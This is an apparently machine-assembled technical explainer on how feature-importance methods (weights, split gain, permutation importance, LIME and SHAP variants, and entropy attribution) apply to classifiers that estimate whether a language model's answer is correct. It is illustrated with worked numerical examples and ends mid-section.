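# Feature-importance explanations for classifiers that predict whether a language model's answer is reliable

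## What does a reliability classifier do, and what is there to explain?

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. A reliability classifier is a second, much smaller model that uses a set of measurements of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. An organisation can use the estimate to hold back doubtful answers, or to send only those to a human checker. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) tested such filtering on open-ended questions from Google searches. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was right 28% of the time overall, and 63% of the time on answers whose confidence score exceeded 0.6.

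People who receive such a score often want to know where it came from. The usual explanation is a list of importance scores, which rate how much each measurement mattered, either for one answer (a local explanation) or over a whole dataset (a global explanation). A local list might read "agreement between repeated answers, +0.21; answer length, −0.14". The word "mattered" can refer to the classifier, the data or the language model, and an importance score that is right about one of these can be wrong about another.

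### From a question to a probability

Training a reliability classifier starts with a set of questions whose answers are known. The language model answers each question, a marking procedure labels each answer correct or wrong, and a program turns each answer into a row of numbers, called features. A standard learning algorithm then fits a function that predicts the labels from the features.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses standard components and needs only the text a language model produces. Researchers had already proposed many uncertainty scores, which are single numbers meant to track whether a model is likely to be wrong. Anyone who deploys one has to test it first on labelled questions. The pipeline splits this test data into a training set for fitting the classifier and a reference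 set that records past questions and whether the language model got each one right.

For a new question, the language model first answers at its most deterministic setting, and the classifier predicts whether this answer is reliable. The language model then answers the same question 20 more times with more randomness. A separate model compares these 20 answers pair by pair and estimates whether each one implies the other. The pipeline uses these estimates to compute four uncertainty scores, which measure how much the answers vary. Next, it finds the 20 questions in the reference set that are most similar to the new one. These supply another 44 features: whether the language model answered each of the 20 correctly, how similar each is to the new question, and the mean and standard deviation of both lists. All the features go into either a logistic regression or a random forest, whichever ranks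 answers better. The classifier never receives the wording of the question or the answer, so an explanation of its output can only be about these features.

Other systems use other features. One is agreement between repeated answers, measured most simply as the share of extra answers that exactly match the original. Looser versions count answers that match in meaning. Stated confidence is the language model's reply when asked how sure it is. It takes little compute to get but can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigned to the words or word fragments it produced. On 12,032 multiple-choice questions, *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) found that DeepSeek-v3.2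 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.554 when right and 0.249 when wrong. Internal features come from inside the network. They include activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers, and attention patterns, which record how heavily the model drew on each earlier word. *U-Space* (2026) fits a logistic regression directly to activations as one of its baselines. Other features describe the question, such as its subject or format, or the model's record on similar questions.

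### The classifiers, and how to grade them

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

An invented classifier has two features: agreement, with weight 3, and length in hundreds of words, with weight −0.5. Its constant is −1. An answer with agreement 0.9 and 50 words gets σ(−1 + 2.7 − 0.25), or 0.81. A 400-word answer with the same agreement gets σ(−1 + 2.7 − 2), or 0.43. The main attraction of the method is that readers can see the whole computation. Mbacke and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of the weights and so tends to push some of them to exactly zero.

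Transparent weights are no use if the classifier predicts poorly. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried combining their scores with logistic regression, but most of the individual scores beat it, so they used a weighted average instead, with weights tuned on graded answers. Logistic regression did well for Mbacke and colleagues, who used different features and newer language models.

A decision tree sorts answers into groups through a series of threshold questions (is agreement above 0.7? if so, is the answer under 100 words?). The share of correct training answers in a group becomes the estimate for any new answer that falls into it. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Boosted trees are grown one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. *BEACON* (2026) feeds 31 features, all computed from text the language model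 generates, into boosted trees and reports much better results than with a small neural network. The flexibility of trees makes them harder to interpret. A feature has no single weight, because its effect depends on the values of the other features, so methods such as SHAP are used to estimate its importance.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. When GPT-4.1 answered real Google queries, Mbacke and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.715 for the model's stated confidence and 0.709 for the best of the four scatter scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the classifier only slightly outperformed the best scatter score (0.782 against 0.769), and with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the best scatter score was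 marginally ahead.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps between each bin's average stated probability and the share of its answers that are correct, weighted by bin size. Calibration is separate from ranking, since a classifier that gives every answer the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the answers. Calibration can also change while ranking stays the same. GPT-4.1's stated confidence on the Google queries had a calibration error of 0.322, and rescaling it with one fitted number cut the error to 0.016 without changing the order of the answers or the AUROC. Explaining why one answer ranks above another therefore doesn't fully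 explain why its score is 0.8 rather than 0.6.

### What "correct" means in the data

All of this depends on the labels. Multiple-choice answers can be marked mechanically. For free-text answers, researchers mostly use either string matching, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, or a judging model, a second language model that decides whether the two mean the same thing. (Mbacke and colleagues do not say how they marked the free-text answers in their data.) Both methods make mistakes, but string matching makes many more. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people marked each of 200 answers. The agreement score with their marks was 0.723 for a judging model and 0.142 for ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

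It is still large enough to change which features look good. The same work tested perplexity, a feature built from token probabilities, on answers by the model Mistral-7B. On the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from the judging model. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain how this can happen. Marking errors unrelated to a feature only add noise and at worst pull its measured AUROC towards 0.5, but errors correlated with the feature bias the AUROC and can make the feature look better or worse than it is. They show that one common form of ROUGE favours short answers. A classifier fitted to such labels will learn that longer answers are more often marked wrong, even if they aren't more often wrong. In their tests, judging models agreed best with human marks, but they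 warn that using the same model as the judge and as the source of a feature could reintroduce this bias.

### Three readings of one number

Suppose now that a user gets a long answer with a confidence of 0.43, and the explanation lays most of the blame on length.

One reading is that the classifier's output would have been higher for a shorter answer. In the invented example above, this follows from the arithmetic, whether or not long answers are really worse. A second reading is that long answers in the data are more often wrong. This is an empirical claim, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found it true on one dataset with widely varying answer lengths. For one model, the share of answers containing fabricated content rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. The third reading is that the language model went wrong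 because its answer was long. That may be true, since every extra sentence is another chance for error, but hard questions may instead draw long answers, with the difficulty causing the errors. In that case, cutting the padding from a wrong answer would raise its score from 0.43 towards 0.81 without correcting it.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the distinction exact by defining when a feature has no importance. A feature has no functional importance if changing it, with the other features fixed, never changes the classifier's output. It has no statistical importance if it carries no information about the label. Here the paper separates the information a feature carries alone from the information it adds once the other features are known. For example, if the label is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone is informative, but together they determine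 the label. A feature has no causal importance if intervening to set it to any value doesn't change the distribution of outcomes.

Even in ordinary classifiers, a feature's functional importance can differ from its association with correctness. Two of the four scatter scores in the pipeline of Mbacke and colleagues come from the same table of comparisons, and on GPT-4.1's answers their AUROCs differ by no more than 0.001 on any of the four datasets. A logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty may therefore drop one of them. The dropped score then has no functional importance, but its association with correctness is unchanged. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) fits a logistic regression on five features but replaces it with a single feature whenever that feature does better on validation data. In the cases where this happens,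 the other four features may still be informative about the answers.

The causal reading requires the most additional assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a single feature has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it, provided its values are assigned at random and two further conditions hold. Agreement and token probability are not assigned at random, because both arise from the same model working on the same question. For some features, the causal reading hardly makes sense. The 20 extra answers play no part in producing the answer being assessed, so editing them until they all agreed would raise the confidence without changing whether that answer is true. A steady answer can also be wrong. As *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out, a model that has memorised a false version of a fact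 can be highly confident in it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the confusion of attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. They note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

Different people need different readings. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant rejected by a bank's model with a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug. The applicant needs to know what the model computes. The biologist does not care about the model and would rather see credit spread over all the genes associated with the response, including any the model ignored. Similarly, a developer repairing a reliability classifier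 needs to know what the classifier computes, while someone studying which kinds of answer tend to be wrong would rather see all the features associated with wrong answers, including any the classifier ignored.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drives the output of the model it explains, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on keeping the two separate. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. They also imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions,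 even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its output. So an explanation isn't necessarily faithful just because it helps people or they approve of it.

A plausible explanation of a reliability classifier's prediction is easy to mistake for a faithful one. "The model gave five different answers, so the confidence is low" sounds right even if the classifier actually relied on the type of question. A faithful explanation has to match how the classifier works, so an importance score can describe the classifier perfectly without explaining what happened inside the language model.

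Even for the classifier alone, faithfulness needs a more specific definition. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace this to choices that the general definition leaves open, beginning with what the explanation claims about the model. For example, "Answer length, −0.14" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which length the comparison starts from and what happens to the other features as length changes.

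## How do the main methods assign importance to a feature?

The common methods differ in where they start the comparison and in how they treat the other features, and a small invented classifier is enough to show most of the consequences. It has two features. One is a, the average similarity between repeated answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is s, the number of distinct meanings among those answers. Over the dataset, a averages 0.7 and s averages 2. The classifier is a logistic regression:

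logit = −1 + 3a − 0.5s.

The logit is the total before the function σ converts it to a probability. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5.

### Weights and contributions

The simplest importance score is a feature's weight, which is the change in the logit when that feature rises by one unit and the other stays fixed. The score is global because the same weight applies to every answer. One extra meaning lowers the logit by 0.5, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.61. One extra unit of similarity raises the logit by 3, but that unit covers the whole range from no resemblance to perfect agreement. If similarity were recorded as a percentage, its weight would fall from 3 to 0.03 and the predictions would not change. A ranking by raw weight therefore depends partly on the units chosen for each feature.

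Standardising removes the units. It multiplies each weight by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how widely the feature varies over the dataset:

standardised weight = w_j × sd_j.

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for a and 1.5 for s, the standardised weights are 0.6 and −0.75, and similarity loses its sixfold lead. This score is still global, but it gives the effect of a typical-sized change in the feature. It also depends on the dataset. On easy questions, where repeated answers nearly always agree, a hardly varies, so its standardised weight shrinks even though the classifier is the same.

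Neither kind of weight explains the score of one particular answer. Take an answer with a = 0.4 and s = 4. An answer with average features has a logit of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52, while this one has a logit of −1.8 and a probability of 0.14. A local score divides the difference between the features by multiplying each weight by the feature's distance from its mean, μ:

contribution of feature j = w_j(x_j − μ_j).

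Similarity contributes 3 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.9, and the number of meanings contributes −0.5 × (4 − 2) = −1.0. Together they account for the whole drop of 1.9. The number of meanings lowered the confidence slightly more, even though its raw weight is only one-sixth as large.

The mean is only one possible starting point. If the answer is instead compared with a clean one, with a = 0.9 and s = 1, the contributions are −1.5 each. Sarpong and Commey give a starker example, a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets half the credit when the starting point is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the starting point is (1, 0), and both explanations are correct for the starting point they use.

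### Split gain in trees

Trees have no weights, but they do have splits, and a program that grows a tree already computes how much each split helps. *XGBoost* (2016), which describes a widely used system for boosted trees, scores a split by

gain = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ.

L and R stand for the left and right branches. G is the sum of the first derivatives of the loss over the answers in a branch, H is the sum of the second derivatives, and λ and γ are penalties on complexity. With the usual loss for yes/no outcomes, each answer's first derivative is p − y and its second derivative is p(1 − p), where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

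Suppose there are 100 answers, 50 of them correct, and the classifier so far gives each a probability of 0.5. A split at a = 0.7 puts 50 answers in each branch, with 40 of the correct ones on the high-similarity side. G is 25 − 40 = −15 on that side and +15 on the other, and H is 12.5 on both. With the penalties at zero, the gain is ½(18 + 18 − 0) = 18. The importance of a is the sum of the gains from all splits on a, over all trees. This global score measures how much the splits on a feature reduced the loss on the training data as the trees were grown.

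A score of this kind depends on the order in which the tree splits. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show the problem with two small trees that predict a risk from fever and cough. The first tree splits on fever first and outputs 80 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. The second splits on cough first and adds 10 whenever there is a cough, so cough matters more than it did in the first tree. If gain is measured by squared error and all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the gain for cough falls from 800 to 625 and the gain for fever rises from 400 to 800. Cough now ranks below fever, even though its effect on the prediction has increased.

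Gain has a theoretical justification. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that it recovers the mutual information between a feature and the label in an infinite collection of fully grown, totally random trees, but becomes biased in the finite collections of greedily split trees that people use. Gain is also biased towards features with many possible split points, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) mention in passing in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. This matters here because a can take hundreds of values and s only a handful, so similarity may be rated as more important simply because it is measured more finely.

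### Permutation importance

Another global method leaves the inside of the classifier alone. It measures the classifier's loss on a dataset, shuffles one column so that each answer receives some other answer's value of that feature, and measures the loss again:

importance of j = (1/n) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

Here n is the number of answers, f is the classifier and L is the loss. The score measures how much worse this fitted classifier would predict if the feature carried no information. Because the formula uses the labels, a feature can change the predictions a lot and still get a low score if the changes don't make them more accurate.

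*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses the ratio of the two losses instead of the difference. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the classifier doesn't rely on the feature. The ratio can also be below 1, for instance when the classifier treats a feature as a sign that an answer is reliable but it actually indicates the opposite.

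Hooker and Mentch show that in a linear regression fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature with weight w increases the expected squared error per row by 2w² times the feature's variance. This is twice the square of the standardised weight, so shuffling and standardised weights rank the features identically. This agreement no longer holds for flexible models when features are correlated, because shuffling then produces rows that could not occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that uses gender and pregnancy as features and would have to make predictions for pregnant men. In a classifier of answer reliability, shuffling might assign six distinct meanings to a set of nearly identical answers with a similarity of 0.98.

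The effect appeared in a simulation with ten features whose true weights were known. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of these five had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a true weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the right order. This happens because a forest has no training data near the impossible rows, so its predictions there depend on how its trees extrapolate and can lie far from the original predictions.

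In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) favour restricting the shuffle as a remedy. One of their procedures transforms every feature to a bell-shaped scale, predicts the chosen feature from the others, shuffles only the part that the prediction missed, and transforms the result back. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features has a particular form, known as a Gaussian copula. The restricted score has a narrower meaning than the ordinary one because it measures reliance only on the information in a feature that the other features don't contain.

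### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a local method for any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the observation that a complicated function may look almost straight close up. The program generates many altered versions z of the input x, asks the classifier for its output on each, and fits a simple linear model g to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close to x. It looks for the g that minimises

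Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/κ²).

D is a distance, κ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω is a complexity penalty. In the paper's experiments, Ω caps the number of features in the explanation. The coefficients of g are the importance scores.

In the original version, each coefficient belongs to a switch that keeps or removes part of the input, such as a word. With numerical features, one can vary the values themselves, and each coefficient is then a slope. For the answer with a probability of 0.14, the slopes in a very small neighbourhood are close to p(1 − p) times the weights, or 0.37 for similarity and −0.06 per distinct meaning. These slopes describe how the score would change from its current value, not how it came to be low. Similarity has a positive slope because increasing it would raise the score, but its contribution measured from the mean was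 −0.9, so a reader who mistakes the slope for the contribution gets the sign wrong.

The slopes also depend on the answer's feature values. At the average answer they are 0.75 and −0.12, twice as large, because σ is steeper near its midpoint. If g approximates the logit instead of the probability, they are 3 and −0.5 for every answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses this choice. The logit is the more natural target because, like a linear function, it can take any real value, but the coefficients then don't describe changes in the probability that the user sees.

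LIME relies on random samples and on settings that no theory determines, above all the width κ. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. More samples cannot help if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to x, as a tree is at every threshold, because no linear g describes it well there. LIME can still measure how poorly g fits the samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this to the user.

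### Shapley values and SHAP

The two contributions in the example add up on the logit scale but not on the probability scale, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. Starting from the average answer, changing only a to 0.4 lowers the probability from 0.525 to 0.310, a drop of 0.215. If s has already changed to 4, the same change in a lowers the probability from 0.289 to 0.142, a drop of 0.147. The credit for similarity therefore depends on which feature changes first.

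The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players, averages over all orders. Similarity gets −0.18 and the number of meanings gets −0.20, which together make up the drop from 0.52 to 0.14. For d features, forming a set N, the general formula is

φ_j = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{j}} [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

S is a set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the classifier's expected output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j.

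Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies this formula to a model's prediction. They showed that, for a given v, only one way of dividing the prediction has three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction minus the starting value, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Split gain violates the third property. In the second fever-and-cough tree, SHAP gives a patient with both symptoms 35 for cough and 30 for fever, which is the right order. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to w_j(x_j − μ_j), so the earlier contributions of −0.9 and −1.0 are SHAP values.

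SHAP values are local, meaning that each one describes a feature's contribution to a single prediction. To get a global score, analysts usually average the absolute values over the dataset, since signed values tend to cancel out. This score measures how far a feature typically moves the output from its average, whether or not that improves accuracy. For this reason alone, features ranked by mean absolute SHAP value can appear in a different order than when ranked by permutation importance.

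Computing the formula directly takes 2^d evaluations of v. The classifier of Mbacke and colleagues, with 48 features, would need about 281 trillion for one answer. Lundberg and Lee's general shortcut, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for different sets of revealed features, much as LIME does with its switches. They worked out the weighting for which the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly:

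weight of a set of size k = (d − 1)/[C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. In practice KernelSHAP samples only some of the sets, so its output is an estimate. For trees there is a faster method, TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues derived by tracking how all the subsets flow down the branches at once. It computes exact values, and they report 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

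Two explanations of the same classifier can still differ because one divides the logit among the features and the other divides the probability. Boosted trees add up their outputs on the logit scale, so their SHAP values are often in log-odds. For the same answer, a similarity feature may correctly be assigned −0.9 in log-odds and −0.18 in probability.

### When features overlap

If the classifier also has a third feature that is an exact copy of a, the data cannot determine how to divide the old weight of 3 between the two. The weights (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (5, −2) all add up to 3, so they produce the same logit for every answer, but they lead to different explanations. For the answer with a = 0.4, the contributions of a and its copy are −0.9 and 0 with the first weights, −0.45 and −0.45 with the second, and −1.5 and +0.6 with the third.

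The third explanation has a reversed sign, so low similarity between the answers appears to have raised the confidence. This is true of the formula, since raising the copy lowers the logit when a is held fixed, but in practice the two always change together. A reader who concludes that the classifier rewards disagreement would be wrong, and could not detect the error from the list of contributions.

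Global scores handle identical features no better. By Hooker and Mentch's formula, a linear regression with weights (3, 0) gives the pair permutation importances of 18 and 0, in multiples of the variance of a. With weights (1.5, 1.5), the importances are 4.5 and 4.5, half the previous total, and with (5, −2) they are 50 and 8. The restricted shuffling of Borgonovo and colleagues would give both features zero, because neither contains information that the other lacks. Deleting either copy and refitting the classifier also gives that copy an importance of zero.

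When two features are near-copies, the penalty used in training often determines which weights they get. An ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. This gives 3 for both (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) but 7 for (5, −2), so the penalty rules out (5, −2) without separating the other two. Small accidents of the data then determine the weights, and one feature may end up with a weight of zero. A penalty on the squared weights is 9 for (3, 0), 4.5 for (1.5, 1.5) and 29 for (5, −2), so it favours the even split. Changing the penalty may therefore make a feature "important" even though the predictions barely change.

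Features in this field are often near-copies of each other, though exact copies are rare. Similarity and the number of meanings both come from comparing the same repeated answers, as do the two nearly interchangeable scores in Mbacke and colleagues' pipeline. Token probabilities and stated confidence may overlap with these features too, since a hard question can affect all of them at once. As a developer adds measures of agreement, each one may look less important even while the classifier relies more on agreement overall. Adding up the contributions of the whole group is safer. In the example, the total for a and its copy is −0.9 under all three sets of weights.

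Fisher and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict almost as well as the best one. For feature a in the example, this range runs from no reliance to the most that the limit on the weights allows, so readers could learn almost nothing about the prediction problem from a single score for it. A narrower range can support a conclusion. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending whose formula they couldn't inspect, and concluded that race and sex were probably not its dominant factors.

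### Two kinds of SHAP value

The definition of SHAP leaves open what it means for a feature to be unknown. There are two main choices for v(S), and they agree only if the features are independent:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with the other features drawn from the dataset regardless of x_S;

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], with the other features drawn from cases that share the known values.

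Chen and colleagues call the second kind observational. Knowing that the similarity is 0.4 determines the value of its copy under the conditional choice but gives no information about it under the interventional choice. If s is independent of the similarity and its copy, the SHAP values on the logit scale are as follows.

| Weights on a and its copy | Interventional SHAP values | Conditional SHAP values |
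|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | −0.9 and 0 | −0.45 and −0.45 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | −0.45 and −0.45 | −0.45 and −0.45 |
| 5 and −2 | −1.5 and +0.6 | −0.45 and −0.45 |

Conditional values remove the ambiguity, but they give half the credit to a feature whose weight may be zero. They can also change the ranking of correlated features. In the classifier without the copy, suppose that similarity (a) and the number of distinct meanings (s) have a correlation of −0.8 and that each predicts the other linearly. A similarity of 0.4 then suggests 3.8 distinct meanings, so revealing a alone lowers the expected logit from 0.1 to −1.7. Revealing s as well lowers it to −1.8. In the other order, revealing s lowers it to −1.54, and revealing a then lowers it to −1.8. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are −1.03 for similarity and −0.87 for the number of meanings. The interventional values were −0.9 and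 −1.0, so the two methods disagree about which feature contributed most to the low score.

Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no importance, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with the features the model uses. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP could help detect bias, since a model can depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded.

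Two further experiments support their view that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from a lending company and replaced each applicant's features with their means, starting with the feature that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This is expected, because in a linear model the interventional value is the change that such a replacement produces. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. When the model used an ℓ1 penalty, conditional SHAP rankings recovered more of the 40 than interventional rankings did. A mixed penalty, which also counts the squared weights, spread the credit among correlated genes without any change to SHAP.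 For building reliability classifiers, the mixed penalty is perhaps more useful than conditional SHAP, since changing a penalty is easier than estimating conditional expectations.

The main practical obstacle is estimating these expectations, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names as the disadvantage of the conditional version. Chen and colleagues avoided the difficulty by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, but a count such as s doesn't. The interventional version is easy to compute but has the same fault as shuffling, because it runs the classifier on combinations of feature values that never occur. A report that says only "SHAP" doesn't identify which version it used because, according to Sarpong and Commey, KernelSHAP is interventional by default, while TreeSHAP offers both an interventional mode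 and one that approximates the conditional version from the training data in each branch.

Interventional SHAP better fits the first reading of an importance score, as a description of the classifier's computation, because it always gives zero to a feature that the formula ignores. Conditional SHAP fits the second reading, the link between a feature and correctness, only loosely, because it divides up the classifier's output without using the correctness labels. Like interventional SHAP, it gives zero to a feature that predicts correctness but is independent of everything the classifier uses.

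Neither version gives the third reading, the cause of the language model's success or error. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another choice of v(S), which sets the known features by intervention and lets the effects spread according to an assumed causal diagram. A feature that influences another gets credit for the indirect effect. If two features are correlated only because they share a cause, the values are the same as in the interventional version, which ignores the correlation. This seems to be the case for similarity and the number of meanings, since both summarize the same answers, so the causal version would add nothing for them. Even when it gives different values, the causal version explains what changes the classifier's output, not what made the language model's answer wrong.

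### Attributing uncertainty instead of probability

So far every method has explained a probability, a logit or a loss. A smaller group of methods explains how uncertain a prediction is. The usual measure is entropy, which for a yes/no outcome is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a two-outcome event, where one outcome has probability p, is 1 bit at p = 0.5, when both outcomes are equally likely, and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

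In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) use Shapley values to explain a prediction's uncertainty instead of its mean. They motivate this with an example in which a quantity Y varies randomly around a mean X, and a second feature Z determines how widely it varies. Ordinary Shapley values for the predicted mean give all the credit to X and none to Z, even though Z determines how far the prediction can be trusted. In their experiments, they keep the Shapley formula but replace v(S) with the expected entropy of the prediction when the features in S are known. The contributions then add up to the entropy of the prediction being explained minus the average entropy over the dataset.

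Explaining a reliability classifier's uncertainty is different from explaining its predicted probability that an answer is correct, because a feature can reduce the uncertainty while making the answer less likely to be correct. Relative to the average answer, the answer with a = 0.4 and s = 4 lowers the entropy from almost 1 bit to 0.59, with similarity contributing −0.19 bits and the number of meanings −0.22. Both features also lower the probability of correctness. Because the language model produced four different meanings, the classifier predicts with fairly high confidence that the answer is wrong. A user who takes "this feature reduced the uncertainty" as a sign of reliability would therefore trust answers that are probably wrong. Conversely, a feature that raises the probability of correctness from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the answer much more trustworthy but leaves the entropy at 0.88 bits.

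In Watson and colleagues' example the mean and the spread could vary separately, but for a yes/no outcome the probability determines the entropy completely, so attributing the entropy of a single probability adds no information about the classifier's output. For a random forest, Watson and colleagues split the entropy into the average entropy of the individual trees, which represents uncertainty in the data, and a remainder, which comes from disagreement among the trees and represents uncertainty about the model. A forest can output 0.5 because every tree gives 0.5, in which case all the uncertainty is in the data, or because half the trees give 0 and half give 1, in which case all of it is about the model. SHAP values for the model uncertainty could show which features make an answer unlike those in the training data, which explanations of the probability alone would not show.

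*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to predictions with several parts, such as bike rentals in eight successive two-hour blocks. It attributes uncertainty to features at three levels. The first level covers the uncertainty of each part separately, the second covers the uncertainty that remains in each part once the earlier ones are known, and the third covers the uncertainty of the whole sequence. A positive value means that a feature makes the prediction more uncertain than the population average.

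They checked the levels on artificial data in which each of four features had a known role. The feature that affected only the mean received zero at every level. The feature that affected only the correlation between the parts received zero at the first level but had the largest negative contribution at the second. A reliability classifier with a single output has no parts to correlate, so all three levels would be the same. The levels would differ for a classifier that scores each claim in a long answer and also models how the errors are correlated. A feature might then leave the probability of each claim unchanged but still affect how likely the claims are to all be wrong at once.

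## Which features do published analyses report as important?

Most published importance rankings for reliability classifiers put a measure of variation at or near the top, such as how much a language model's answer changes when the same question is asked again. This is probably right as a broad statement about the data, but more specific claims about which kind of variation matters most and why usually rest on importance scores that cannot support them.

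### Agreement between repeated answers

An early example dates from June 2024. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, trained logistic regressions on features that need only the text a language model produces. They used six methods to expose an unsure model:

- Resampling leaves the prompt alone and generates five answers, three of them with random sampling.
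- Paraphrasing translates the text from English to French and back.
- Reordering shuffles up to five sentences that contain names.
- Repetition picks one sentence that contains names and repeats it three times.
- Stopword removal deletes common words such as "the" and "to".
- Splitting cuts the answer in two, and another model estimates how likely it is that one part contradicts the other.

Paraphrasing, reordering, repetition and stopword removal change the passage that comes with a question, or the question itself if there is no passage. Every method except splitting produces five answers, and each set of five yields two features. Similarity is the average ROUGE overlap between pairs of answers. The meaning count is the number of groups left after combining answers that imply each other, so "excellent, great, bad, subpar, fantastic" has a meaning count of 2. Splitting yields one feature,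 the highest contradiction probability, and needs an answer of at least two sentences. The question-answering prompts asked for only a few words, so in practice splitting drops out and ten features remain.

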